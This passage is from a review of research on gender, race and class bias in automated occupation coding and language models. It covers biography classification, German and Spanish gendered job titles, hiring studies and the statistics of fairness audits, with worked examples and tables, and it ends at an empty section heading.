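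Lin and colleagues also square the gap in each occupation, average the squares and take the square root, so that opposite gaps don't cancel out. If a model favoured women by 30 points among nurses and men by 30 points among surgeons, the plain average of the two gaps would be 0, but this figure would be 30. It was 28.5 points for Llama-3.1 and 25.6 for Llama-3.2. These results aren't comparable with the 16.5-point gap for surgeons in 2019, because Lin and colleagues used a reduced version of the dataset, and small numbers of men or women in an occupation produce large gaps by chance, which squaring exaggerates. Their own correction reduced the figure for Llama-3.1 to 6.5 points, so the task doesn't inevitably produce a gap as large as 28.5.

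An easier version of the task also shows a gap. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, asked a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to choose between the right occupation and one similar alternative, such as nurse or physician. They score bias from the squared gaps in the 28 occupations, where 0 means no gap. Then they trained the model on human-written biographies, had it write new ones and trained it again on those, several times over. In one version, the model continued real biographies from their opening words:

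| Stage | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.4% | 10.3 |
| After training on human-written biographies | 80.1% | 13.2 |
| After four rounds on its own biographies | 81.9% | 20.4 |
| After five rounds | 77.4% | 19.4 |

After four rounds, accuracy was slightly higher than after training on human text, but the bias score had risen by half, which a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed. In another version, the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples. The bias score rose to 18.8 after two rounds and then fell to 13.5 after five, when accuracy was down to 71.7%. The lower bias score is hardly an improvement, since gaps can also shrink when a model gets worse for everybody.

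Some studies, such as *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026), instead use the same biographies to compare how often a model predicts each occupation for women and for men. Even a perfect classifier would show a gap by this measure, because women and men in the data have different jobs.

These are all open models, many of them small, so the results don't show how the strongest commercial models would do. The task also differs greatly from coding to 1,016 O\*NET-SOC occupations, which include many more pairs of similar jobs where a name could change which one the model picks.

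### Race and class

Researchers know much more about the effect of gender than about that of race or class, partly because English pronouns reveal gender in almost any biography. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that their method would work for race or socioeconomic status if the data recorded them. An and colleagues chose names associated with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans, but their main results concern gender.

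The broadest evidence comes from embeddings. Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, developed a procedure called FISE to find which combinations of groups a word is associated with. Using embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text, they calculated whether the embedding of each of 143 occupations from federal labour statistics was closer to words for White or Black people, men or women, and rich or poor people. Combining two of these comparisons puts each occupation in one of four groups, such as White men. They then checked whether the workforce data put it in the same group.

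The last column of the table, worked out from their workforce figures, gives the score on all 143 occupations for someone who always guessed the most common group:

| Groups | Agreement, all 143 occupations | Agreement, clear-cut occupations only | Always guessing the most common group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race | 57% | 69% | 48% (White men) |
| Gender and class | 47% | 70% | 33% (rich men) |
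| Race and class | 51% | 70% | 53% (White and rich) |

Charlesworth and colleagues report that none of the figures for the full set of 143 occupations differed significantly from chance. Their test statistics are consistent with a chance level of 50%, which is strict for a choice among four groups. Compared with the constant guess in the last column, the embeddings did better for the two combinations that include gender, but slightly worse for the combination of race and class.

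Agreement was higher for occupations with large workforce differences, such as those with fewer than 30% or more than 70% women. But there were few of these, so the margins of error are wide. For gender and race, the 95% interval runs from 53% to 82%.

Many of the embeddings' mistakes associated mostly female occupations with White men. The examples listed in the paper include judges, accountants and bartenders, and women were 55% to 59% of the workers in the listed occupations. The workforce data associated 37% of occupations with White women, but the embeddings associated only 20% with them. An occupation counted as White if the White share of its workers exceeded the Black share by more than 50 percentage points, so a "Black" occupation could still have a White majority.

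FISE tests associations between words and doesn't assign occupation codes to biographies, so it can't show that an automated coder would misclassify a Black woman who is an accountant. It does show that the embeddings tested contain associations a coder could pick up. The choice of embedding also affects the results. When Charlesworth and colleagues repeated the exercise with personality traits, the web-text embeddings linked the most traits to White men, but those from BERT, a model that takes a word's context into account, linked the most to White women.

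*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in which text in African American English led language models to suggest less prestigious jobs. The models were responding to the dialect, so deleting the writer's name would not have helped. This result is closer to classification than the others, but the models were suggesting a job for the writer rather than identifying the one they had.

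No study cited here tests whether social class changes the occupation predicted from a biography. Class plausibly could, because biographies mention schools, clubs and places, and people with less education may describe the same work in plainer words. Tests of race can also unintentionally measure the effect of class. Keita and colleagues point out that a name conveys education, income and citizenship as well as race, so changing the name may change those impressions too.

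### When a model invents the worker

Tests of free text generation give the model no evidence about a person's work, so its answer rests almost entirely on associations. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, a paper from 2025, reports the occupations that Llama-3.1-70B gave to invented people. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) lists these among the most common:

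| Stated group | Most common occupations |
|---|---|
| White | Software engineer 48%, marketing specialist 34% |
| Black | Teacher 74%, principal 10% |
| Hispanic | Teacher 74%, nurse 24% |
| Asian | Dentist 46%, software engineer 42% |
| Men | Software engineer 44%, teacher 42% |
| Women | Teacher 54%, software engineer 10% |

These differences are far larger than any in the classification studies, which is expected when the model has little information besides the person's group. A biography describing ten years of writing software would probably outweigh the effect of the group. Names alone can have a similar effect. According to *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), the model Apertus-8B-Base often completed a sentence about what a graduate "wants to become" with "nurse" or "teacher" for names like Lisa and Mary, while the completions for names like Robert and Charles included soccer player and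 musician.

Other studies instead give the model an occupation and let it choose the person's gender. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had each of several models write 7,950 stories about people in different occupations. In the median occupation, fewer than 20% of the characters were men, compared with 47.3% of real American workers.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) traced this tendency through the training of the open model OLMo 3. After its initial training on large amounts of text, the model went through three further stages meant to make it more useful. The odds that it would write about a woman rose with each stage, to 2.3, 2.8 and 3.1 times those of the initial model. Women were over-represented compared with the US workforce except in heavily male occupations, where the male stereotype persisted. The examples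 used in the first of those stages contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, too small a difference to explain the change.

The share of surgeons who are women in a model's stories is a separate measure from the true positive rate (TPR) for women, which is the share of female surgeons the model labels correctly. Neither figure determines the other, so a model that writes about many female surgeons can still fail to recognise a real one.

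### When a model judges applicants

Hiring studies give the model a real or realistic résumé and ask for a judgement, such as a score, a ranking or a salary. In one of the largest, Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five language models estimated a salary, listed ten suitable job titles and wrote a short recommendation for every version.

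Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate, by 1% to 2.8%. The job titles, the output closest to an occupation code, differed much less clearly. Men's lists leaned slightly towards management. The lists for a man and a woman often contained different titles, but a model can also give different lists for the same résumé, so a raw count of differences overstates the effect of gender.

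Names accounted for only part of the salary gap. The male and female versions also contained different descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues then varied these words separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded words raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they explained roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. This fits the finding in *Bias in Bios* that scrubbing leaves much of the difference in place.

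Race effects depended on the model. In the role of an ordinary recruiter, GPT-3.5 gave significantly different salaries in 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups, while Llama did so in none. Part of the variation may come from the markers of race. When the researchers asked four models to identify the intended group, the models were almost always right for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but were right for only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the White ones.

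In other hiring studies, the group that benefits varies, sometimes even for the same model. In *FAIRE* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku slightly favoured women when it scored résumés one at a time, but ranked men higher when it compared candidates (men's average rank was 1.37 and women's was 1.63, where 1 is best). Keita and colleagues describe one earlier study in which language models favoured White over Hispanic applicants, and another in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men.

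The designs of these studies can be reused to test an O\*NET-SOC coder, although their results can't be carried over to one. A developer could take job descriptions with trusted codes, insert many names from each group, and count how often the predicted code changes. Running some identical inputs twice would show how much of this variation is random. The sample should include vague descriptions, where a name could affect the prediction most, and the developer should test any difference in wording, such as dialect, separately from the names.

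## Testing whether gendered job titles receive different codes

In some languages, a job title reveals gender without a name or pronoun. A German teacher is a *Lehrer* or a *Lehrerin*, and a Spanish lawyer is an *abogado* or an *abogada*. An automated coder can therefore respond to gender even when it receives only the title. Langezaal and colleagues note that people in large health studies frequently describe their jobs in two to four words, so the title is often most of the coder's input.

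The masculine and feminine forms of a title name the same occupation, so they should get the same code. A test of titles compares words rather than groups of people, because Germans have traditionally used the masculine for everybody, and a woman who teaches may well call herself a *Lehrer*.

### Thirty-nine pairs of German titles

In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter ran the most direct test so far. They used a 2019 telephone survey in which 1,379 adults in Germany described their current or last job. Professional coders had given each answer a code from the KldB, the German taxonomy. The researchers found 39 job titles that appeared in both a masculine and a feminine form, such as *Ingenieur* and *Ingenieurin* (engineer). They kept the first answer with each form, which left 78 titles, each with the code given to that answer.

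The KldB describes each of its 1,286 occupations with a definition, a list of typical tasks and some example titles. Kononykhina and colleagues tried these texts alone and in every combination, making seven versions of the reference text. They then used each of five multilingual embedding models to retrieve the five occupations closest to each job title they tested.

A pair counted as different if the two lists of five differed in at least one occupation. Depending on the model and the reference text, this happened for 54% to 82% of the pairs, or 21 to 32 of the 39:

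| Embedding model | Pairs with different lists | Correct code among the five | Accuracy gap between the forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 54–72% | about 50% | under 10 points, in either direction |
| Alibaba | 54–77% | about 50% | under 10 points, in either direction |
| Gemini | 59–82% | about 50% | under 10 points, in either direction |
| OpenAI | 56–77% | 62% | up to 18 points, mostly favouring feminine titles |
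| IBM | 64–77% | 51% | small, except for 15 points favouring masculine titles with one reference text |

Longer reference texts did not reliably make the lists more alike. With Gemini, 59% of pairs differed when the text had definitions and examples, and 77% when it also had tasks.

For *Autor* and *Autorin* (author), the first suggestion was the same, but three of the five suggestions differed. The masculine title returned composers and publishing managers, and the feminine returned editors and notaries. Notary is an odd suggestion for an author, but someone who always accepts the first suggestion would never notice it.

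### How much the percentages establish

A pair counts as different if even one suggestion changes, so the same percentage could describe a small effect or a large one. A rate of 54% means that 21 pairs have different lists. The share of all suggestions that changed would be 11% if each of these pairs differed in one of its five suggestions, and 54% if each differed in all five. The fifth and sixth closest occupations may also be almost equally close to a title, so a tiny change in the embedding could swap them.

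The study has no control to show how often a harmless rewording changes the list. If typing titles without their capital letter (*autor* for *Autor*) changed at least one suggestion for half of them, most of the 54% would come from the coder reacting to any edit rather than to gender. This is a real possibility, because in ESRA's *Measurement and coding of job-related information* (2025), a conference programme, Kononykhina and Schierholz describe a similar coder that was sensitive to capitalisation as well as to gendered titles. They give no rate for either.

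The largest accuracy gap came from the OpenAI model with definitions and examples as the reference text. The correct code was on the list for 72% of feminine titles and 54% of masculine ones, or about 28 and 21 titles out of 39. The paper doesn't report how many pairs were right only in the feminine and how many only in the masculine, so we can't calculate how likely this seven-title difference is to be chance. A split as uneven as 7 to 0 would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time, and one as uneven as 12 to 5 about 14% of the time. The gap was also one of 35 (five models with seven texts each), and with that many comparisons, one or two are likely to look impressive by chance.

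Another difficulty is that the reference labels belong to different respondents. The first *Angestellter* (employee) in the survey and the first *Angestellte* may have had different jobs, and the paper doesn't report that their codes matched. If the codes differed, a coder that produced identical lists for both titles could be right about one and wrong about the other.

The study shows that the gendered ending of a job title affects these embedding models' output, since the lists would otherwise have been identical. It does not show that women's jobs get worse codes, because the gaps are small or inconsistent for most models and the largest one favours feminine titles.

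### Designing a larger test

A better test would start from one job description with a trusted code and change only the ending of the title, making a true counterfactual pair. The developer would then make harmless edits to the same titles, such as a change of capitals or a common typing error, and subtract the rate at which these change the result:

Gender effect = rate of change after switching gender − rate of change after a harmless edit

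No single edit is a perfect control. Capitalising a letter, for example, doesn't lengthen the title as the two-letter suffix *-in* does. It helps to use several kinds of edit and report the rate for each.

The test also needs enough pairs. If the coder gets only one of the two forms right in 20% of pairs, and its accuracy is 5 percentage points higher for one gender's forms, the developer would need about 630 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A survey of 1,379 people won't supply that many, but official lists of German job titles are long enough.

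Kononykhina and colleagues included *Krankenpfleger* and *Krankenpflegerin* (nurse) among their titles, but many German women in the job call themselves *Krankenschwester*, a traditional title based on the word for "sister". A test that only switches endings misses this title. Kononykhina and colleagues also suggest testing neutral titles such as *Lehrkraft* (teacher) and inclusive spellings such as *Lehrer\*in*.

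The test should record whether the final code changes and how far it moves, because a switch from manager to clerk matters more than a switch between two kinds of secretary. It therefore has to run the whole coder, including any language model that makes the final choice. If the model chooses from a longer list of codes, as in Langezaal and colleagues' tool, a change at the bottom of the list would often not affect the result. But the model could also introduce a gender effect of its own. *GRUFF* (2026), which studies how language models choose German pronouns, lists occupations for which they overuse "he" or "she" in a pattern that suggests stereotyping.

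No published study seems to have tested gendered titles on a coder in which a language model picks the final code. The closest recent work, *Between the Embedding and the Prompt* (Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, 2026), reports 119 experiments on German survey answers with different embedding models, language models, prompts and category texts. How people described their work affected the results more than any choice of model or design, and accounted for about three quarters of the variation. This sensitivity to wording makes a test of gendered titles more pressing.

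A survey could avoid the problem by asking about tasks, since "I teach children to read" has no gendered ending in German. But *The Impact of Question Framing on the Performance of Automatic Occupation Coding* (Kononykhina, Kreuter and Schierholz, 2025) compared the two kinds of question in a German survey experiment and found that automated coders did better with answers to the job title question. Asking both questions and coding each answer separately would show how much the title changes the code.

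### Matching titles to other titles

Recruitment software often compares one job title with another instead of assigning a code. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of matching for gender bias, using 99 pairs of masculine and feminine titles in German, 81 in Spanish, 75 in Portuguese and 60 in French. The researchers machine-translated English titles, using "He is" and "She is" to produce the two forms, and corrected only the Spanish translations by hand. Five embedding models then ranked thousands of other titles by similarity to each form.

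To compare the two rankings, García-Sardiña and colleagues used rank-biased overlap (RBO). Let *o*(*d*) be the number of titles that appear in the first *d* places of both rankings. For rankings of length *k*, their formula is:

RBO = (1/*k*) × [*o*(1)/1 + *o*(2)/2 + … + *o*(*k*)/*k*]

Identical rankings score 1, and two random rankings score about 0.5 on average. The models scored between 0.83 and 0.95, so switching gender reordered some titles in every language. But with this formula, changes at the top of a long ranking, which is the part a recruiter sees, have little effect on the score. In a ranking of about 2,600 Spanish titles, swapping the top 20 with the next 20 would lower the score by only about 0.01.

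The rankings for "lawyer" are an example of such a change. For the masculine *abogado*, two of the top 20 titles contained a word for an associate or assistant, and most of the others were legal specialisms. For the feminine *abogada*, eight of the top 20 were junior positions, including a legal intern, and one was a town planner. García-Sardiña and colleagues chose this example because it had the lowest overlap of any Spanish pair for that model.

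The gender of the titles in the database also affected accuracy. In Spanish, masculine queries found better matches than feminine ones in a database of masculine titles with all five models. With a database of feminine titles, feminine queries did better in four of the five. In German, masculine queries usually did better with either database, though errors in the uncorrected translations may have contributed. A developer who finds a gap between masculine and feminine queries should therefore check which forms the database contains before attributing it to the embedding model.

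The TalentCLEF competitions, in which research teams test their software on the same employment data, provide a broader comparison. Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025*, report results for titles that professional linguists had translated into masculine, feminine and neutral forms. The table shows some of the entries. Matching accuracy is mean average precision, which is higher when suitable titles appear near the top of a ranking:

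| Entry | Matching accuracy, Spanish and German | Overlap between masculine and feminine rankings |
|---|---|---|
| AlexU-NLP | 0.521 | 0.976 |
| NLPnorth | 0.469 | 1.000 |
| NT | 0.435 | 0.780 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.336 | 0.915 |
| Ixa | 0.171 | 1.000 |

Ixa translated every title into English, which removed the gendered endings, but its matches were the worst in the competition. The most accurate entry was also highly consistent without handling gender specially, so developers don't have to choose between accuracy and consistency.

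NLPnorth's perfect consistency is harder to explain, because the team reported no method for reducing gender bias. *NLPnorth @ TalentCLEF 2025* (2025) describes training data built from the titles, alternative titles and descriptions in ESCO, the European taxonomy. If the classifier learned to put the masculine and feminine forms of a title in the same class, it would produce identical rankings for both. Deliberately merging the two forms is one possible remedy for inconsistent rankings.

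In 2026 the competition moved from titles to invented résumés. Teams ranked candidates for a vacancy, and the organisers switched the names and job titles between masculine and feminine but left the rest of each résumé unchanged. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2026) reports average overlaps from 0.70 to 0.99. The most consistent entry also ranked first at matching English vacancies to Spanish résumés. Because names and titles changed together, the results can't show which of them affected a candidate's rank. The baseline scored only 0.79 even in English, where few titles mark gender, so names probably caused much of the difference in rankings. The organisers warn against treating a high score as comprehensive proof of fairness.

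### Biographies in four languages

Longer texts also contain words with gendered endings. Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, extended the *Bias in Bios* method to 82,863 Spanish, 59,490 French and 12,976 German biographies. They searched for the masculine and feminine forms of each job title and removed names and pronouns before testing. Words such as *licenciada* (graduate) can still show that a Spanish biography is about a woman.

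Zhao and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between women and men in each occupation, ignored its direction and averaged the results. The table shows this gap for multilingual BERT, an early language model, trained either on the language itself or on English first:

| Language | Occupations | Men per woman | Gap, trained on that language | Gap, trained on English first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
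| English | 28 | 1.2 | 7.3 points | – |
| Spanish | 72 | 2.7 | 4.2 points | 5.5 points |
| German | 27 | 3.5 | 4.9 points | 7.5 points |
| French | 27 | 2.5 | 8.8 points | 9.0 points |

The gaps are not consistently larger in languages that mark gender, but the occupations and the proportions of women differ too much to rank the languages fairly. The last two columns are more useful for adapting an English coder. Starting with English widened the gap in all three languages, though only slightly in French. Part of the increase may come from Zhao and colleagues dropping some occupations for the second test. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) uses the same collection and reports that no such biographies were available for other languages.

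### What English hides

An American list of occupations can hide this problem. The SOC has one entry for firefighters, so a developer who tests a coder with the word "firefighter" has no second form to try. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020) translates English occupation titles into German and renders this one as *Feuerwehrmann* and *Feuerwehrfrau*. Anyone who translates the SOC for use in Germany has to decide which forms to include for hundreds of entries. If they include only the masculine forms, feminine titles may match less closely, as they did in Spanish. Translating the survey answers into English instead removes most gendered endings, but it can introduce errors that a test on English titles would not reveal.

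English still has some gendered job titles, even though the Department of Labor revised its titles in the 1970s, a change that Time linked to equal employment law. An earlier Time article gave the example of "salesman" becoming "sales representative" under the new rules. The 2018 SOC includes an occupation called "Waiters and Waitresses", and people continue to use the old titles regardless of the official list.

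Zhao and colleagues found a larger gender difference in English embeddings for jobs with two forms, such as waiter and waitress, than for jobs with one, such as doctor. They compared how close the masculine form of a job is to words like "he" with how close the feminine form is to words like "she". The average difference was 0.114 for jobs with two forms and 0.048 for jobs with one. A standard method for removing gender bias from embeddings cut the difference by about three quarters for jobs with one form, but by only about a quarter for jobs with two. These figures are based on distances between words, so they don't show how many waitresses would get a wrong code.

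The risk is probably small for "waitress", which the SOC lists. It may be greater for "seamstress", because the SOC has separate codes for hand sewers, sewing machine operators, and tailors and dressmakers. A man who alters suits would probably write "tailor" and match the last of these, while a woman doing the same work might write "seamstress" and match any of the three. "Foreman" suggests a building site or a factory, but a woman in the job may prefer "supervisor", which could equally mean an office or a shop and so gives the coder less information about her work.

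Developers can check many gendered job titles without running a model. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, each title in the SOC's file of job titles belongs to exactly one occupation, so looking up pairs such as "foreman" and "forewoman" would show whether both forms are listed and whether they have the same code. If only one is listed, a system that relies on exact matches will match that form and miss the other.

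## Measuring errors by group and choosing a yardstick

Swapping names or endings shows whether a marker changes the code, but not how often real women and men get the wrong one. For that, a developer has to audit the coder on real job descriptions with trusted codes. Suppose an audit covers 1,000 women and 1,000 men who all work as managers, with these results (all invented):

| Code assigned | Women | Men |
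|---|---|---|
| Manager (correct) | 800 | 880 |
| Administrative assistant | 150 | 60 |
| Another job | 50 | 60 |

The coder correctly classifies 80% of the women and 88% of the men. How much this 8-point gap means depends on how the developer found the 2,000 people, determined which of them were women and established that they were all managers.

### Deciding who belongs to which group

The groups compared in an audit should depend on how the codes will be used. If a job site will use them to choose which vacancies people see, the audit should cover every group that could lose out. It should also cover combinations of groups, such as Black women, because a gap for them can be missed in the averages for all women and all Black people.

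The most reliable way to learn someone's group is to ask them. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* compares self-identification with administrative records and inference from names, and considers self-identification the most valid measure of how people see themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) lists other options, such as combining the records with a dataset that already contains demographic information.

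Résumé datasets often have names but no demographic data, so researchers infer gender and race from the names. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* used classifiers with test accuracies of 93.4% for gender and 84% for race. Averages like these can hide large differences in error rates between groups. In *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) checked several tools against what 19,924 social scientists reported about themselves. The most popular gender tool misgendered 4.6% of people overall, but it misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. It was wrong for 43% of Chinese women and every non-binary person. The best race tool misclassified fewer than 10% of White and Chinese people, but between 55% and 80% of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African people.

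More recent tests show the same weakness. Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026) tested three tools on the names of 11,999 marathon runners in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*. The most accurate tool predicted the wrong gender for 0.4% of Europeans and 12.8% of Asians, partly because Chinese names that have different characters and are usually given to different genders can look identical in the Latin alphabet. Keeping only predictions with at least 90% confidence cut this tool's error rate among the names it classified from 4.8% to 1.1%, but left about a fifth of the runners without a predicted gender.

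Wrong labels also distort the gap between groups. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, derive the effect for race, and the same algebra works for gender:

Measured gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the share of men among the people labelled as women, and *b* is the share of women among the people labelled as men. If *a* is 10% and *b* is 4%, the 8-point gap shrinks to 6.9 points, because each group's figure includes some people from the other group.

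This formula assumes that names affect the outcome only through the group. A coder that uses names as input may break that assumption. It could treat an Italian man called Andrea as a woman, and the inference software could make the same mistake, so the gap need not shrink. The audit would then compare people with female-looking names to people with male-looking names. That comparison is a sensible test for discrimination by name, and Lockhart and colleagues accept name-based inference when perceived gender is the subject, but it is a poorer test of how well the coder works for women.

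Inference can even exaggerate a gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found that, in mortgage data, assigning people to a racial group once its probability passed a threshold tended to overstate the disparity in loan approvals, while weighting people by their probabilities tended to understate it. Probabilities do help estimate group sizes. Chasalow and colleagues found that assigning each Florida voter to the most likely group overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities reduced the error to 1.4 points. An audit would benefit from asking at least a few hundred of the people for their gender and race and comparing their answers with the inferred labels.

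### Drawing the sample

The developer shouldn't choose the 2,000 managers from the people the coder classified as managers. That sample would leave out the 150 women coded as administrative assistants, and the coder would look much better than it is. Using another program's codes can cause a similar problem. The career study chose its test records by the codes Lightcast had assigned, and the researchers warn that these codes may not reflect the records' true occupations.

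A random sample avoids this but may have to be very large. If 2% of workers were managers and half of those were women, finding 1,000 female managers would take about 100,000 records. A smaller sample can be enough if it includes many records with a managerial word in the title or a manager code among the coder's top ten suggestions, plus a random sample of the rest. Weighting each record by 1 divided by its chance of selection then keeps the extra managers from distorting the results.

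The number of people needed depends on how small a gap matters. For two separate random samples, the 95% margin of error of a gap is approximately:

Margin = 1.96 × √[*p*w(1 − *p*w)/*n*w + *p*m(1 − *p*m)/*n*m]

Here *p*w and *p*m are the accuracies for women and men, and *n*w and *n*m are the group sizes. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin is about 3 points, so the true gap is probably between 5 and 11 points. With 39 in each group and the same accuracies, the margin is about 16 points, so the data would be consistent with anything from a 24-point disadvantage for women to an 8-point advantage. About 330 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points.

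Samples of 100 are common but leave wide margins of error. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of image generators, used 100 pictures for each combination of model and occupation, which gave each percentage a margin of error of about 9.8 points. In 16 of the 80 combinations, the share of men was so close to 50% that the audit treated the result as only indicative.

A developer who compares women and men in all 23 major groups of the SOC should expect about one statistically significant gap by chance, even if the coder treats everyone equally. Choosing the main comparisons before seeing the results reduces this problem. Counterfactual pairs need a different formula for the margin of error, because it depends on how many pairs the coder gets right in only one version.

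### Labelling without seeing the group

Two people should code each record independently, without seeing the name, the gender or the program's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. In *Associations of self-reported occupational exposures and settings to ALS*, the reviewers who checked computer-assigned SOC codes similarly did not know which participants had ALS, so their expectations about dangerous jobs could not influence the codes. Hiding names and pronouns removes the obvious clues to gender, though not all of them.

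The career study used a weaker method to compare its coder with Lightcast's. For each case, three crowdsourced workers saw a job title, an employer and a proposed code, and rated how accurate the code was. Their agreement was very low, at 0.093 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 0.21 among the more accurate workers. Seeing a proposed code may also make people more willing to accept it.

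Trained coders disagree too, especially about exact occupations. In *Midlife occupational cognitive requirements protect cognitive function in old age*, two raters who coded people's longest-held jobs to O\*NET agreed on the major group for 86% of jobs, the minor group for 74% and the specific occupation for 66%. The developer should therefore report agreement separately for women's and men's records. If coders agreed on 75% of the men's records but only 65% of the women's, poorer labels for women might explain some of the gap in the automated coder's accuracy.

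Double coding 2,000 records is feasible. In *Methods and feasibility of collecting occupational data*, which covers 20,427 American jobs, raters took an average of 1.3 minutes to code a job's industry and occupation. At that speed, two coders would need about 87 hours in total. At the slower rate that Langezaal and colleagues give, 2,700 jobs a month, the work would take about six weeks of one person's time.

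### What each measure misses

The accuracy figures don't show which wrong occupations the coder assigned. In the manager example, it classified 15% of the women as administrative assistants but only 6% of the men. This downgrading rate is 2.5 times as high for women, and the 9-point gap has a margin of error of just under 3 points. A coder could also be equally accurate for both groups and still be biased. For example, it could classify 88% of each group correctly but misclassify the other 120 women as administrative assistants and the other 120 men as chief executives.

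Women are half of the actual managers but only 800 of the 1,680 the coder classified correctly, or 47.6%. This is the compounding effect that De-Arteaga and colleagues described. A published count would also include people from other jobs who were wrongly classified as managers. If these were 20 women and 80 men, women's share of the count would fall to 46.1%. To find these people, the audit has to include assistants and other workers as well as managers.

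Scoring only exact matches treats small and large errors alike. Langezaal and colleagues' coder did worst on the major group for managers and senior officials, with 13.6% correct. It coded 2.3% of directors and chief executives correctly, but classified nearly half of them as general managers of some kind, in the same major group. Across all jobs, 42.6% of codes were exactly right and 70.7% had the right major group, so about half of the wrong codes were still in the right major group.

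Counterfactual pairs don't capture differences in how groups describe their work. Suppose the developer gives the 1,000 women men's names, changes nothing else, and the coder now places 830 of them correctly. Names then account for 3 points of the 8-point gap, and the other 5 must come from elsewhere in the records. Women might write that they "supported" a team where men write that they "led" it, or women and men might manage different kinds of work.

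### Giving worse errors more weight

An error measure can account for severity by giving each error a score and averaging the scores over everyone in the group. In the SOC hierarchy, the score can be the number of levels at which the assigned code differs from the right one. This is 0 for an exact match, 1 for a different occupation in the same broad occupation, and 4 for a different major group. The score can also be the difference in typical pay or skill level between the two occupations.

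In the example, suppose that everyone in "another job" got a code for a different kind of manager, in the same major group but another minor group. Suppose also that managers typically earn \$120,000, these other managers \$105,000 and administrative assistants \$45,000. Both kinds of manager are at skill level 4, and assistants are at level 2.

| Cost of an error | Average for women | Average for men | Women's cost divided by men's |
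|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any wrong code | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.7 |
| Levels of the hierarchy | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.8 |
| Pay | \$12,000 | \$5,400 | 2.2 |
| Skill levels | 0.30 | 0.12 | 2.5 |

The women's pay figure, for example, is 15% of \$75,000 plus 5% of \$15,000. Weighting errors by pay or skill widens the disparity because most of the women's errors were downgrades, compared with half of the men's.

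Each way of weighting errors has drawbacks. The hierarchy is easy to use, but it sometimes separates similar jobs. ISCO-88, for example, puts bookkeepers and accounting clerks in different major groups despite their similar tasks. Skill levels and pay may reflect existing biases in the taxonomy or the labour market, so misclassifying childcare workers could seem to do little harm because their pay is low. It is also best to report upgrades and downgrades separately, since they can cancel out in an average.

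The right way to measure how serious an error is depends on what the codes are for. The career study assigns the same wage to everyone with the same code in the same state and year, so pay is a natural measure. Its rating scale also took seniority into account. Workers were told to give a related job 3 out of 4 if it was at the same level and 2 if it was at a different one, and the researchers counted an average of 3 or more as correct. A manager coded as another kind of manager could therefore count as correct, but one coded as an assistant should not. In a study of workplace hazards, an error matters if it changes the person's estimated exposure.

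### The case for US labour statistics

The audit so far compares the coder's results for women with its results for men. Many bias tests instead compare a model's output with US labour statistics, usually the share of women in each occupation. In *Unboxing Occupational Bias*, Gorti, Chadha and Gaur (2024) call these statistics authoritative and treat a model as less biased when the jobs it gives women match them more closely.

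The figures are public and cover hundreds of occupations, so researchers who disagree about what would be fair can still use the same baseline. Comparing output with them can also reveal overcorrection, which a test only for exaggerated stereotypes could miss. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) examined fictional workers that four models produced for 41 occupations. In 16% of the 164 model-occupation pairs, most of the fictional workers were of the gender that is the minority in the real occupation.

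Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, show how much the choice of yardstick matters. They gave models ambiguous sentences with two jobs and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun meant, with "unknown" as an option. Two of their three scores are imbalance, which is 0 if "he" and "she" lead to the same choices, and the workforce slope, which is about 2 if the choices follow the real gender mix and negative if they go against it.

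| Model | Imbalance | "Unknown" answers | Workforce slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.070 | 48.9% | 0.091 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 0.242 | 17.0% | −0.859 |
| GPT-4 | 0.422 | 0.1% | 1.537 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.574 | 0.1% | 2.098 |

GPT-4o mini was the study's most biased model by the first measure, but it matched the workforce almost perfectly. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures conflict by definition, because a model can't both match an unequal workforce and treat both pronouns alike.

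They also asked 58 people to choose the least objectionable answer to similar questions. The respondents' choices had a workforce slope of 1.414, and they chose "not sure" only about a quarter of the time. This is some evidence that people prefer realistic answers to evasive ones, but the group was small, and the result doesn't settle what a model should do.

### The case against them

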